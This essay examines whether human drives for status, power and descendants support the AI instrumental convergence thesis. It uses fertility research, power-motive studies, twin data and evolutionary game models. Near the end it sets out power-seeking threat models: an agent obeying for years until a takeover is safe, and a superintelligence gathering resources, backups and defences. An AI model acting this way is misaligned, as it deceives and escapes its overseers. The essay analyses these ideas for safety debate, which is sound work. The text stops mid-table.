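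The evidence about status is weaker on both points. Infants expect bigger individuals to get their way, but they could understand this without wanting status themselves. By the time children visibly compete for rank, they have had years to learn that attention and approval bring comfort and treats. Researchers also can't easily observe whether the desire for status fades when status brings nothing else, because in ordinary life it nearly always brings something else.

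Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing what status leads to. They could offer people a title that carries no privileges, among strangers they will never meet again, and measure how much money they would give up for it. People who want status only as a means should pay nothing once they understand the terms. Willingness to pay could still reflect a learned habit, so researchers would also have to repeat the experiment in societies where high rank brings very different benefits. If people learn to want status from its rewards, the desire should be weaker where status has brought them little, whereas a built-in desire should be present even where neighbours ridicule anyone who tries to rise above them.

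Boehm's account of levelling slightly favours a built-in desire for power, since foragers would hardly need to watch so closely for would-be leaders if nobody wanted to lead. But a man who gives orders in a foraging band may also have calculated that he could get away with it and keep more of the meat. On present evidence, people plausibly want respect or deference partly as an end, and seek money and office largely as means to this and other things. The case that hunger, sexual desire and curiosity are built in is much stronger than the case that a desire for power is.

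## Why did wealth stop bringing more children?

In most modern societies, people could afford to raise far more children than they have. Researchers can use this to test whether people want descendants or only the things that once led to having them.

The demographic transition is the fall in death rates, and later in birth rates, that accompanies economic development. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* reports that the number of children per mother typically fell from more than five to fewer than three, and that in most of Europe this happened between the late 19th century and about 1970. Worldwide, women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have about 2.3, according to *Parental Education and Children Ever Born Among Women in Bangladesh*.

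Animals usually have more young when food is plentiful, so it is odd that families shrank as people grew richer. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, pointed out that within modern urban societies, too, people with more wealth, success or measured ability tended to have fewer children. He called this the central theoretical problem of sociobiology, because sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, assumed that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their genes' share of the next generation. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining noted that sociobiologists usually cited these people as support.

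### Who has more children now?

The pattern has since changed in some countries, at least for men. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2022) used tax registers to add up the incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. By age 50, men in the lowest income groups had fewer than 1.5 children on average, while those in higher groups had well over two.

In *Income and fertility*, Kolk reports that among women born in 1940, those with higher incomes had fewer children, while among women born in 1960, those with the lowest incomes had the fewest. This change is partly due to how he measured income, which included child allowances and parental leave payments that go mostly to mothers. When he counted only earnings from work, higher income went with more children only among the youngest women in the study.

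Much of the difference comes from childless people, who tend to have low incomes. Hopcroft (2022) reports that US studies have also traced the link between men's income and family size mainly to childlessness among poor men. In her analysis of survey data from 2014, husbands had more biological children if their own income was higher and fewer if their wife's was. Income also seems to matter more than it used to for whether American men marry. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich?*, income explained 2.5% of the variation in whether men born between 1890 and 1910 had ever married by middle age, and about 20% for men born in 1973.

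These correlations don't show that having more money leads men to have more children. Fathers may work harder, or employers may favour them, and the qualities that help a man earn may also help him find a wife. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by comparing Swedish lottery players aged 18 to 44 within groups where only chance determined how much each person won.

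Men had an average of 0.056 more children over the next ten years for every million kronor they won, an increase of 13.6%. A million kronor is about $140,000, or more than five years of the median Swede's disposable income. At that rate, one extra child would take about $2.5 million. Women who won had no clear increase in births. Unmarried men who won also became more likely to marry within five years, mainly those with below-average incomes. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that changes in marriage account for 20–40% of the extra births.

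So wealth still causes men to have slightly more children, and Vining's puzzle no longer holds in its original form for Swedish men. The smaller puzzle is why few winners used the money to have another child, since Sweden subsidises childcare and parental leave and most of them could presumably have afforded at least one more.

### Do small families pay off later?

Parents who have few children might still end up with more descendants if each child inherits more money and a better start in life. But the advantage would have to be large. A couple with two children would have as many grandchildren as a couple with six only if each of the two had, on average, three times as many children as each of the six.

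Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, looked for this advantage among 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and traced their descendants up to 2009. To compare families whose youngest members had not finished having children, they estimated how many more children each living descendant would have. They gave less weight to more distant descendants, who share fewer genes with the original generation.

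People who grew up in small families got better marks at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. Children from families with one or two children got marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. Most of these advantages persisted, more weakly, among the original parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

Small families did not lead to more descendants. People from large families had higher death rates, but on average they still had at least as many children as people from small families. In the next two generations, the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive childhood or marry, and did not have more children. Members of the Uppsala group who had more children could expect more descendants in the long run, even when their families were among the largest. The average member had 1.7 children,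 far fewer than the number that would have maximised their descendants.

Sons of low-status parents had fewer children than sons of high-status parents, and often had none. But this difference had disappeared by the next generation. By 2009, the high-status families had fewer great-great-grandchildren, mainly because each generation had started having children later.

Healthy people may both have large families and pass on their good health, which would make large families look more beneficial than they are. The people in this research also came from one part of a country with an unusually generous welfare state. Still, it would take a very strong bias to hide an advantage big enough for small families to end up with more descendants. Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) found no evidence from other populations that they do. She adds that modellers have found it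 extremely difficult to create conditions in which families that have few children, and have them late, outlast the others.

### Why people have fewer children

One explanation is that selection gave people a desire for sex and status, which before contraception produced children whether or not anyone planned them. If so, high-status men should still have more sex, even though they don't have more children. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, found this pattern in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. Their status was unrelated to how many children they had, but it explained as much as 62% of the variation in their potential fertility, which Pérusse estimated from how often they had sex. Such estimates rely on men's own reports, and high-status men may exaggerate more.

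Contraception can't be the whole explanation. Births began to fall in much of Europe decades before the contraceptive pill, and high-status families were the first to have fewer children. Contraception lets people avoid having children they don't want, but it doesn't explain why they don't want them.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that wealth stopped bringing more children because the cost of raising a successful child rose. Forager parents can usefully give a child only so much food and training, while parents in a modern economy can keep paying for better schooling almost without limit. Kaplan thinks selection led people to weigh having another child against wealth and status, because both used to help children survive and reproduce. Parents still make this trade-off even though nearly all children now survive.

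The Uppsala data support this account well. Growing up in a small family made children more successful, especially when their parents already had high status, but it did not give the parents more descendants. Lawson and Mace (2010) found a similar difference among British mothers. Poorer mothers reported the greatest costs from a second child, but wealthy and well-educated mothers reported the greatest costs from each child after that. The account fits less well with Kolk's finding that the richest Swedish men have the most children, since those men should gain the most from stopping early. It also explains little about people who have no children to invest in.

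Economists following Gary Becker add that children take up time, which costs high earners more in lost pay. This helps explain why women with high earnings used to have fewer children. A lottery prize makes a person richer without raising their hourly pay, so on this view winners should have more children. Male winners did, but only slightly more, so lost pay is unlikely to be the main reason families are small.

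Others think small families spread by imitation. If people copy those with prestige, and some of them gained it by putting off having children, others may copy their small families along with their more useful habits. This would explain why high-status families had fewer children first and why the change spread to people who gained little from it, but not why the first families changed. It also implies that if rich men continue to have larger families than others, people may start to copy them, but nobody has yet shown this happening.

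The last explanation is that the desire for status itself leads people to have fewer children. *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper, 2016) models parents who can spend resources on having more children, on their children's skills or on social standing. In the model, births fell most when inequality was high and competition for status was intense. In Emory University's *Conspicuous consumption may drive fertility down* (2016), Paul Hooper suggests that our psychology "may be misfiring and causing us to overinvest in social standing." Modern people compare themselves with a huge number of strangers and can buy endless goods to impress them, so they never reach a point where they have spent enough.

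This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the model. The United States is much more unequal than Sweden, yet their birth rates in 2018 were almost the same, at 1.7 and 1.8 children per woman. That comparison doesn't support the idea, but it is a weak test because the countries differ in many other ways. Research within countries also has to separate status from wealth. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2015) found that the two generally had opposite effects on family size in 22 rural Polish communities.

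These explanations are compatible, and Colleran suggests that different causes may have started the decline, spread it and kept birth rates low. The best-supported prediction is that parents who have fewer children make those children more successful but end up with fewer descendants. The idea that small families lead to more descendants in the long run has the least support.

### What this shows about the desire for wealth and status

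Someone whose final goal was to have descendants would treat money as a means to that end. After winning the lottery, they would have more children or pay for relatives to have them. They would turn down a promotion that meant having one child fewer, unless the extra income would lead to more descendants later. Most people do none of this, even though they know how reproduction works. This is strong evidence that people don't pursue wealth and status in order to leave descendants, and it supports the view that they act on motives that used to lead to more descendants.

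The small families of rich people are weaker evidence that people want wealth or status as an end in itself. A couple who stop at two children so that they can afford a better school may want status for their family, or may just want their children to have secure and interesting lives. According to Cesarini and colleagues, earlier research on Swedish lottery winners found that they spent the money gradually, put most of what they invested into safe assets and worked only slightly less. They seem to have wanted security more than rank. Small families show that wealth is no longer mainly a means to having descendants, but people could still want it as a means to almost any other goal.

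### Are humans an evolutionary success anyway?

Some people think this gives a misleading picture of how well human motives serve reproduction. The online essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* responds to the argument that AI systems may fail to adopt the goals they were trained for, just as humans with contraception fail to pursue genetic fitness. It argues that humans have been enormously successful at copying their genes, with more than 10,000 times as many copies as a typical great ape species. Intelligent creatures might have stopped reproducing as soon as they understood how to stop, but humans have not. The essay adds that some people consciously want descendants, and that if other motives failed, genes that encourage this desire would become more common.

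A reader replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. Suppose that 1,000 people inherit a preference for large families and another 1,000 inherit a preference for small ones. If the first group grows by 50% each generation and the second by 10%, they will number about 7,600 and 1,600 after five generations. The second group will be larger than ever, but its share will have fallen from 50% to 17%. Similarly, in the Hawk–Dove game, Hawks spread among Doves even though they make the average animal worse off. A large population therefore doesn't show that its members are doing what selection favours.

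The size of the human population is also weak evidence of what people want. The population has more than tripled since 1950, but much of that growth came from lower death rates. Births per woman roughly halved over the same period, so people have not been using their growing wealth to have larger families. The essay is right that human motives have not led to extinction, and selection may eventually produce people who want more children. But that would take many generations, and culture and technology can much more quickly change what people want and what they can afford.

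Population growth gives some support to the idea that control over resources is useful, since better food and medicine kept more people alive. But most of these people benefited without gaining any power over others, so we can learn little from this growth about whether wanting rank helps the person who wants it.

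## Why do some people want power more than others?

Some people spend decades pursuing high office, while others who are just as able turn down promotions. To explain this difference, researchers need to measure how much people want power, but their two main methods give almost unrelated results.

### Measuring the power motive

The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter thought that people can't reliably report what motivates them, so they studied the stories people write about pictures of social situations. If a picture shows a ship's captain talking to a passenger, one person might write that the captain is threatening to put the man ashore, and another that they are discussing the weather. Coders count how often the characters influence or impress others, or arouse strong feelings in them. Researchers decided what to count by seeing how stories changed after people experienced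 something likely to arouse the desire for power. Winter, for example, showed students a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration.

The score should reflect how much a person enjoys having an impact on others. A teacher who loves inspiring her students could therefore score highly without wanting to command anyone.

Questionnaires ask people directly. Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019), in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, developed one that separates three desires:

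| Motive | What the person wants | What tended to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | To make others do as they say | Anger, verbal aggression, retaliation in money games |
| Prestige | Admiration and respect, mainly for skill or knowledge | Fear of losing their reputation |
| Leadership | To take responsibility for a group and direct it | Emotional stability, helping others, higher rank at work |

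People who scored highly on one motive tended to score highly on the others, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.44. Scores on an older, widely used "dominance" questionnaire correlated at 0.89 with the leadership motive, so some earlier findings about people who want to dominate may instead be about people who want to lead.

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, compared story scores and questionnaire scores for power in 20 samples with 2,282 people. The correlation was 0.038, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.131. Even at the top of that range, the two measures would share less than 2% of their variation.

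McClelland's explanation was that stories reveal what people enjoy, while questionnaires reveal how they see themselves. People may also hide a desire for power because it sounds bad, but that wouldn't explain why the correlation was only 0.139 for the desire to achieve, which sounds good. The same person may also write very different stories from week to week, and Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for disagreement between coders but not for this. But even if the reliability of the story scores were 0.3, instead of the 0.86 they typically assumed, the corrected correlation for power would be only about 0.06.

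A finding about "the power motive" may therefore hold for only one of these measures. Neither method shows clearly whether someone wants power for its own sake. A candidate who wants to be mayor only to get the town a hospital could truthfully say that leading is very important to her.

### Genes, hormones and experience

Twin studies provide evidence about a related trait, whether people hold leadership positions. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Doubling the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation is genetic. If the correlations were 0.30 and 0.15, the estimate would be 30%.

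In *The determinants of leadership role occupancy* (2006), Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues studied 238 identical and 188 fraternal male twins and estimated that genetic differences explained 30% of the variation in the leadership roles they held. They attributed the rest to experiences the twins did not share, a category that in such studies also includes chance and measurement error. Arvey, Zhang and colleagues estimated the genetic share at 32% among 392 female twins.

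Upbringing may still matter. Zhang (2009) found in 143 pairs of male twins that genes made less difference to leadership among men who grew up in richer, more supportive homes with less conflict. That is a small sample for detecting such an effect.

Genes that affect health, intelligence or height could help someone become a leader without making them want to lead. The earlier calculation of how fast selection could strengthen the desire for status assumed that 30% of the variation in that desire is genetic. The twin studies make that figure plausible, but they don't measure the desire itself.

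Pinker attributes megalomania partly to testosterone, but differences in testosterone explain little about how people behave. The meta-analysis *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (Geniole et al., 2020) found a correlation of about 0.05 between aggression and a person's usual testosterone level, and about 0.11 between aggression and short-term changes in testosterone. Giving people testosterone had no clear effect on aggression. Aggression is only one way to seek power, however. Changes in status can also alter testosterone, as *Does the Biosocial Model Explain the Emergence of Status Differences* reports for contests as varied as sports and elections.

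Mehta and Josephs's dual-hormone hypothesis could explain why these correlations are so weak. They proposed that testosterone promotes dominant behaviour only when cortisol, a stress hormone, is low. Combining people with high and low cortisol would then hide much of the effect. The hypothesis might still be right, but *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes a meta-analysis of 33 studies that found only a small interaction between the hormones, and its size and direction varied widely between studies.

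Testosterone's effects may also depend on a person's rank. *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases* describes research on Japanese university sports teams, where older students outrank younger ones. In a bargaining game, men with more testosterone gave in less when they were senior to their opponent. In the first round of the research, junior players with more testosterone gave in more, which would not happen if the hormone simply made men want to dominate, but the second round did not clearly repeat this result.

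Experience can also strengthen the desire for power. Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that people with a low opinion of others had stronger dominance motives, mainly because they wanted to avoid exploitation. Their desire for power therefore looks at least partly instrumental. Among about 9,000 employees followed for up to ten years, the more cynical were less likely to become leaders.

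Having status can make people care about it more. In an experiment, Blader and Chen told some participants, chosen at random, that they were among the most respected people in their industry. In the negotiation that followed, these participants cared more than the others about whether their opponent respected them.

### Why selection might preserve differences

If one level of ambition had always led to the most offspring, natural selection would probably have made everyone about equally ambitious. Suessenbach and colleagues discuss several reasons why selection might instead have left people with different levels of ambition.

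One explanation is frequency dependence, in which a trait becomes less useful as it becomes more common, as in the Hawk–Dove game. Suppose pairs of people have to agree where to hunt. If one leads and the other follows, each gains 6. If neither wants to lead, they waste time and gain 4 each, and if both insist on leading, they quarrel and gain nothing. Would-be leaders do better than followers when leaders are rare and worse when they are common. The two do equally well, averaging 4.5, when a quarter of the population wants to lead.

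Mutation may also explain some of the differences in ambition. Many genes probably affect ambition, and new mutations keep appearing in them. These would make some people more or less ambitious than is best for their reproductive success, and selection would remove the mutations only slowly.

People may also share a tendency to adjust their ambition to their prospects, as von Rueden and Jaeggi suggested. A strong desire to dominate would have been dangerous for someone small and weak, who might have done better as a trusted ally. The table shows what each explanation predicts under conditions like those our ancestors lived in.

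| Explanation | Does ambition depend on a person's prospects? | Do more ambitious people have more children? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency dependence, with inherited types | No | No, both types do equally well on average |
| Mutation | No | Only up to the best level of ambition |
| Adjustment | Yes | Yes, largely because they are stronger or better placed |

The twin studies fit all three explanations. Even if ambition depended entirely on strength, identical twins would be similarly ambitious because they are similarly strong. Blader and Chen's experiment and the research on sports teams give some support to the adjustment explanation, but these studies measured behaviour in brief games and negotiations, not lifelong ambition. Cynical people fit this explanation less well because they want dominance despite having worse prospects of leading, though they may be adjusting to the danger they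 see in others.

A better test would compare identical twins who differ in strength, or follow people before and after a serious injury. If people adjust their ambition to their prospects, the weaker twin should want dominance less, and injured people should want it less than they did before. The explanations can also be true together, for example if mutations affect how strongly people respond to their prospects.

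### Is the desire for status universal?

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) argue that almost everyone wants status. They define it as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which is much closer to prestige than to dominance. They think a motive is fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it doesn't derive from another motive, and it appears in all kinds of people.

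They found support for all four points. In one set of studies, people's status among their friends, colleagues or neighbours had an average standardised association of 0.45 with their well-being. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries linked feeling respected to well-being in every region. These links remained after researchers accounted for how accepted people felt, which suggests that belonging isn't the only reason people want status.

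However, Anderson and colleagues focused on whether the desire for status derives from a need to belong, and did not rule out that people want status because it brings money, help and influence. The international survey also asked whether people felt proud of something and whether others treated them with respect. Everyone in a village can treat everyone else with respect, so wanting respect is different from wanting to rank above others.

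Huberman, Loch and Önçüler found that people in five countries would give up some chance of winning money to receive applause, though how much they would give up varied between countries. Their experiment is close to the test proposed earlier, in which people could buy a title that carried no privileges. The result suggests that people value recognition even when it brings no obvious material benefit, though they could have learned to enjoy applause because it usually brings one.

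Anderson and colleagues don't think the desire for power is universal in the same way. By power they mean the ability to influence others by controlling resources or punishing people. They note that some people actively avoid it. They suggest that admiration may be a more acceptable goal than power, and a more secure one because people form coalitions to remove the powerful. This fits the evidence on levelling and suggests that someone can avoid power because having it is risky, even if they would like what it brings.

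### Are the most ambitious people the most intelligent?

Yann LeCun argues that intelligence and dominance are separate, and he applies this to differences among people. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). The Decoder reports a similar argument, that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

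LeCun is right that leaders usually aren't the smartest people, but they do tend to be smarter than average. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, pooled 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between the two. With that correlation, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also rank higher in leadership about 59% of the time. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used Swedish military test results and found that about 17% of men had at least as much cognitive ability as the median chief executive of a large company.

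These figures measure who leads, not who wants to lead. Intelligent people might lead more often because others choose them, even if they are no more ambitious than anyone else. The evidence is therefore compatible with LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate.

But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on such a desire, because someone can see what influence could achieve without enjoying it. Einstein used his fame in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, but he declined the largely ceremonial presidency of Israel in 1952.

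### Do capable people who avoid power count against the thesis?

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, says in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* that he has the best job in the company because nobody reports to him. Many talented people feel the same way. It may seem odd that they don't want more power if it helps with almost any goal.

For most people, seeking high office would be a poor use of time. Suppose a scientist wants to cure a disease, and running her institute would add 10 units to her progress. Competing for the post would set her research back by 3 units, and she has four equally strong rivals. Her chance of winning is 20%, so her expected gain is only 2 units, and she should stay in the laboratory even if she cares about nothing except the cure. If her chance were 50%, her expected gain would be 5 units, and she should compete.

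The law also makes some ways of taking power very risky. An adviser who tried to seize a president's office would face the police, the courts and other advisers, so advisers' obedience is little evidence of what they would do if they could take over easily and safely. This weakens LeCun's argument, in posts that Futurism reproduces, that since political and business leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves, people need not feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

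People who avoid high office seek power in other ways. They save money, gain qualifications and make useful contacts, which help with many plans.

Some goals can be satisfied with little power, which limits the instrumental convergence thesis more seriously than the costs, rivals and laws that can stop an agent from seeking power whatever its goal. Someone who wants a quiet life with their family may need only a house, some savings and good health, and may gain almost nothing from more wealth, but an agent that wants to cure as many diseases as possible can nearly always use more resources.

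The reply would be empty if defenders of the thesis could use it to explain away every case. People would count as evidence against the thesis if they could gain a lot of power safely and with little effort, knew it would advance their goals, and still refused it. Some people do refuse, often because they think it wrong to control others or to break a promise to step down. They show that an agent's other values can outweigh the usefulness of power. This is evidence against the claim that every capable agent will seek power, but Bostrom claims only that many are likely to.

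## Does competition among replicators favour the same means as planning by one agent?

Defenders of instrumental convergence think natural selection and the chess robot both lead to power-seeking because power is useful. This comparison works only if selection favours roughly the means that a planner would choose. Selection acts on replicators, things such as genes whose features affect how many copies of them there will be. Replicators compete with one another, but a planner may have no competitors, or may not care how well they do.

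### In what sense selection chooses

A plover that sees a fox near her nest may drag one wing as if it were broken and lead the fox away. There is a good reason for this, but neither she nor any of her ancestors need have known it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales, because they explain a behaviour even though nobody has them in mind.

Critics reply that the phrase adds nothing to the history, which is that birds that did this lost fewer eggs and passed the habit on to their offspring. Von Bülow (2014) argues in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that crediting "Mother Nature" with beliefs explains nothing. Unlike a planner, which acts on expectations that may be wrong, selection depends on what actually happened.

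Biologists also describe organisms as agents. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of female rats that kill malformed offspring. Biologists may say the mothers know these young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Alan Grafen has tried to give such talk a mathematical basis by linking the equation for how selection changes a population to the mathematics of choosing the best available option. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* continues his project.

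Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, notes that once a whole population plays an evolutionarily stable strategy, no individual could do better by switching, so each behaves as if it were maximising its own fitness given what the others do. The population may still do badly, as in the case of the injured Hawks.

Veit (2021) reports in *Agential thinking* that Okasha accepts treating an organism as an agent if its traits all contribute to a single goal. But Okasha rejects treating selection itself as an agent, because this suggests that selection steers towards ever higher fitness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warns more broadly of "Darwinian paranoia", the habit of seeing a plot behind every evolutionary outcome.

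Veit offers a case where this habit may have misled biologists. Some bacteria produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of a broth, where they get more oxygen. Others live in the mat and share the oxygen without making glue, so biologists call them cheats. The cheats multiply quickly, and the mat eventually collapses. Yet in one experiment, groups whose life cycle included cheats did better than groups from which the researchers removed them. Cheats can detach from the mat, so they may start new ones. Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see.

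*Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* recommends combining the language of agents with population genetics. This is sensible, and simple arithmetic is enough to show where the comparison with a planner fails.

### Success relative to a rival

Suppose two family lines have 10 members each. The first can either build, which adds 2 members to its own line, or raid, which adds 1 and removes 3 from the second line. The second line does neither.

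| | Own line | Rival line | Own share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build (option A) | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Raid (option B) | 11 | 7 | 61% |

A planner who wants as many descendants as possible will build, because building leaves 12 descendants and raiding leaves 11, but selection favours raiding because it gives the line a larger share of the population.

The difference is clearer if one line inherits a tendency to build and the other a tendency to raid. The builders end up with 9 members and the raiders with 11. Yet building gives a line more members than raiding, whatever the other line does. The raiders would have had 12 if they had built, and the builders only 8 if they had raided. Raiders therefore spread even though raiding leaves them with fewer descendants than building would, whereas a Hawk spreads among Doves because it earns more by fighting than it would by displaying.

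*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes a game with the same structure. Two players get 4 each if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 2. A player who wants a high payoff should choose A whatever the other does. But only B is evolutionarily stable when these two players are the whole population, because a player who chooses B never gets less than the other. Selection can therefore lead both players to choose B and get nothing, which is the worst outcome for each of them.

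The difference comes from the goal, not from whether selection or planning pursues it. A planner who wanted the largest share of descendants would raid too. A farsighted planner who wanted only a large number might also raid if space were scarce. If the next generation has room for only ten individuals, and everyone has an equal chance of a place, building leads to about 5.5 surviving descendants and raiding to about 6.1. Selection resembles a planner whose goal is to outdo others, but most goals are not like that. Someone who wants to cure diseases, for example, gains nothing when a rival laboratory cures fewer of them.

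### Why harming rivals rarely pays

When there are many lines, a raid weakens one rival and leaves all the others unharmed. Suppose there are N lines, all of them build or raid, and each raider harms one other line at random. Raiding costs the raider's line 1 member compared with building, and it costs the average rival 3/(N − 1). Raiders outgrow builders only if

3/(N − 1) > 1,

which requires fewer than four lines. With three lines, a single raider has 11 members and the builders average 10.5. With five lines, the raider still has 11 but the builders average 11.25, and with 101 lines they average 11.97.

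The biologist W. D. Hamilton reached the same condition in 1970 from his theory of kinship. A behaviour spreads, according to Hamilton's rule, if

−C + RB > 0.

C is the cost to the individual that performs the behaviour, B is the effect on the recipient, and R is how genetically similar the two are compared with the population average. Harm makes B negative, so a costly harmful act can spread only if R is also negative. The population average includes each individual's perfect similarity to itself, so its similarity to everyone else is slightly below average. In a population of N, R is therefore −1/(N − 1). With C = 1 and B = −3, Hamilton's rule gives the condition above.

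Hamilton called it spite when an individual harms itself to harm another. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, accept that harming others at random can spread in small populations, but argue that it is selfish because the harmer's own offspring then face less competition. True spite leaves the harmer with fewer surviving offspring, and in their model it can evolve only if individuals direct the harm at those less related to them, so that closer relatives benefit. A likely example is a parasitic wasp whose sterile soldier larvae kill more distant relatives inside a caterpillar, which leaves more food for their own siblings. *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior* likewise finds that in an infinite, randomly mixing population, harming oneself to harm others can't spread unless individuals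 recognise one another's type.

Natural selection can still favour harming rivals in a large population if competition is local. Male fig wasps fight much harder when fewer males share the fig, since killing one of three rivals helps a male more than killing one of thirty. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) summarises a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which spite can evolve because selection depends on local outcomes, not on the state of the whole population.

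Patel and colleagues also examine super-territories, which are larger than their owners need and keep others from using the land. In their model, the territory size that selection favours is inversely proportional to population size. Selection therefore favours taking land merely to deprive others only when there are few competitors.

Our ancestors lived in small groups, but probably not small enough for indiscriminate harm to give an evolutionary advantage. In a band of 30 adults who compete only with one another, harming someone at random gives an advantage only if the victim loses more than 29 times what the harmer does. Competition with people in other bands would raise that threshold. Harming the one person who stands between you and a particular prize is much more worthwhile, but a planner could see that too. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*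 notes that spiteful acts are surprisingly common in humans, although clear examples of spite in Hamilton's sense are extraordinarily rare. People may have other reasons for harming others to their own detriment, such as restraining a bully.

Ill will can also benefit the person who feels it, even in a large population. In an example from Alger, two people fish in the same lake. If both care only about their own payoff, each puts in 4 units of effort and earns 16. If one of them also wants the other to do badly, and gives this half as much weight as her own payoff, she fishes harder, and the other cuts back because there are fewer fish to catch. She then earns 16.02 and the other earns 15.0. If both felt this ill will, each would earn only 14.8.

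Ill will brings a person only a tiny gain, and only if the other person knows about it. If people can't observe one another's preferences, selection in a large, randomly mixing population favours those who care only about their own success. Where people's efforts help each other, as in teamwork, selection in Alger's model favours goodwill instead. A planner could also benefit from a reputation for ill will, and Bostrom notes that an agent might even change its final goals to make the right impression on others.

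### Rank and wealth

Economists call a good positional if its value depends on how much of it other people have. Rank is an extreme case, because anyone who moves up moves someone else down. A person who wants rank for its own sake can therefore gain as much from a rival's disgrace as from their own achievement, just as a family line can increase its share of the population by shrinking another line.

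Wealth is only partly positional. Firewood keeps a family warm however much their neighbours have, and if every family's grain doubles, fewer people go hungry. But if two families are bidding for the same field and both double their savings, the richer one still gets it and pays more. Someone who wants to be rich may want the things money can buy, or to be richer than the neighbours.

People can probably aim either for the highest payoff or for beating the other player. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) cites experiments in which young children tended to go for the highest payoff even in games designed to reward beating the other player. Older children were better at telling which goal suited which game. This evidence isn't strong, according to the paper itself.

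A planner may also have to compare its strength with that of others, even if its final goal has nothing to do with them, because they could take what it needs. The owner of a fort, for example, may have no wish to be ahead of anyone but still has reason to build thicker walls when an enemy gets a new cannon.

### Would a planner without rivals want less?

Bostrom traces much human accumulation to social motives, but he argues that a superintelligence without rivals would still seek more than modest resources. It could use the extra matter and energy to run faster and for longer, make backups and build defences.

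Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to make better plans for the planet and to protect it. Bostrom imagines self-replicating space probes, of which the agent would need to launch only one. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each additional star system were of little use. Similarly, he says that an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there were 32.

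This argument assumes that getting extra resources takes almost nothing away from the goal. Suppose the agent's first check has a 1% chance of catching a mistake that would otherwise ruin the goal, the second 0.01% and the third 0.0001%. If each check sacrifices a thousandth of the goal's value, only the first is worth making. If checks sacrifice nothing, the agent has no reason to stop. A limited goal therefore doesn't guarantee limited acquisition, but it usually would if acquiring more resources meant sacrificing a significant part of the goal's value.

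If people accumulate mainly to keep up with their neighbours, we can learn little from their behaviour about an agent that has no neighbours. Bostrom's conclusion could still be right, but it depends on what technology will make possible.

### Foresight and knowing when to stop

A planner can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* compares this to climbing out of a valley to reach a deeper one, which an agent can do deliberately if it knows the way. Selection generally proceeds by small steps, each of which has to increase reproductive success. Suppose a trait requires two genetic changes, and the first alone reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1, but both together increase it by 5. Selection will usually eliminate the first change before the second appears, whereas a planner could make both at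 once.

A planner may find ways to gain power that no animal has evolved, such as obeying for years until a takeover is safe. It may also avoid a contest because it foresees retaliation. Selection can produce similar caution, but only after reckless individuals have left fewer offspring over many generations.

Planning and selection also differ in when accumulation stops. A planner has enough when the drawbacks of getting more outweigh the benefits. No family line is large enough to be safe from selection, because even a growing line can become a smaller share of the population. Selection still often favours individuals with limited appetites, because an animal that wears itself out defending more land than it can use will leave fewer offspring.

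A planner also gives up a means once it stops working, whereas someone who enjoys deference may keep seeking it after it has stopped bringing other benefits.

### Which motives would a planner share?

The table sorts some human motives by whether a planner with an unrelated final goal, such as proving theorems, would have reason to act the same way.

| Human motive | Planner without rivals | Planner with rivals |
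|---|---|---|
| To stay alive | Yes, if its survival helps the goal | Yes, for the same reason |
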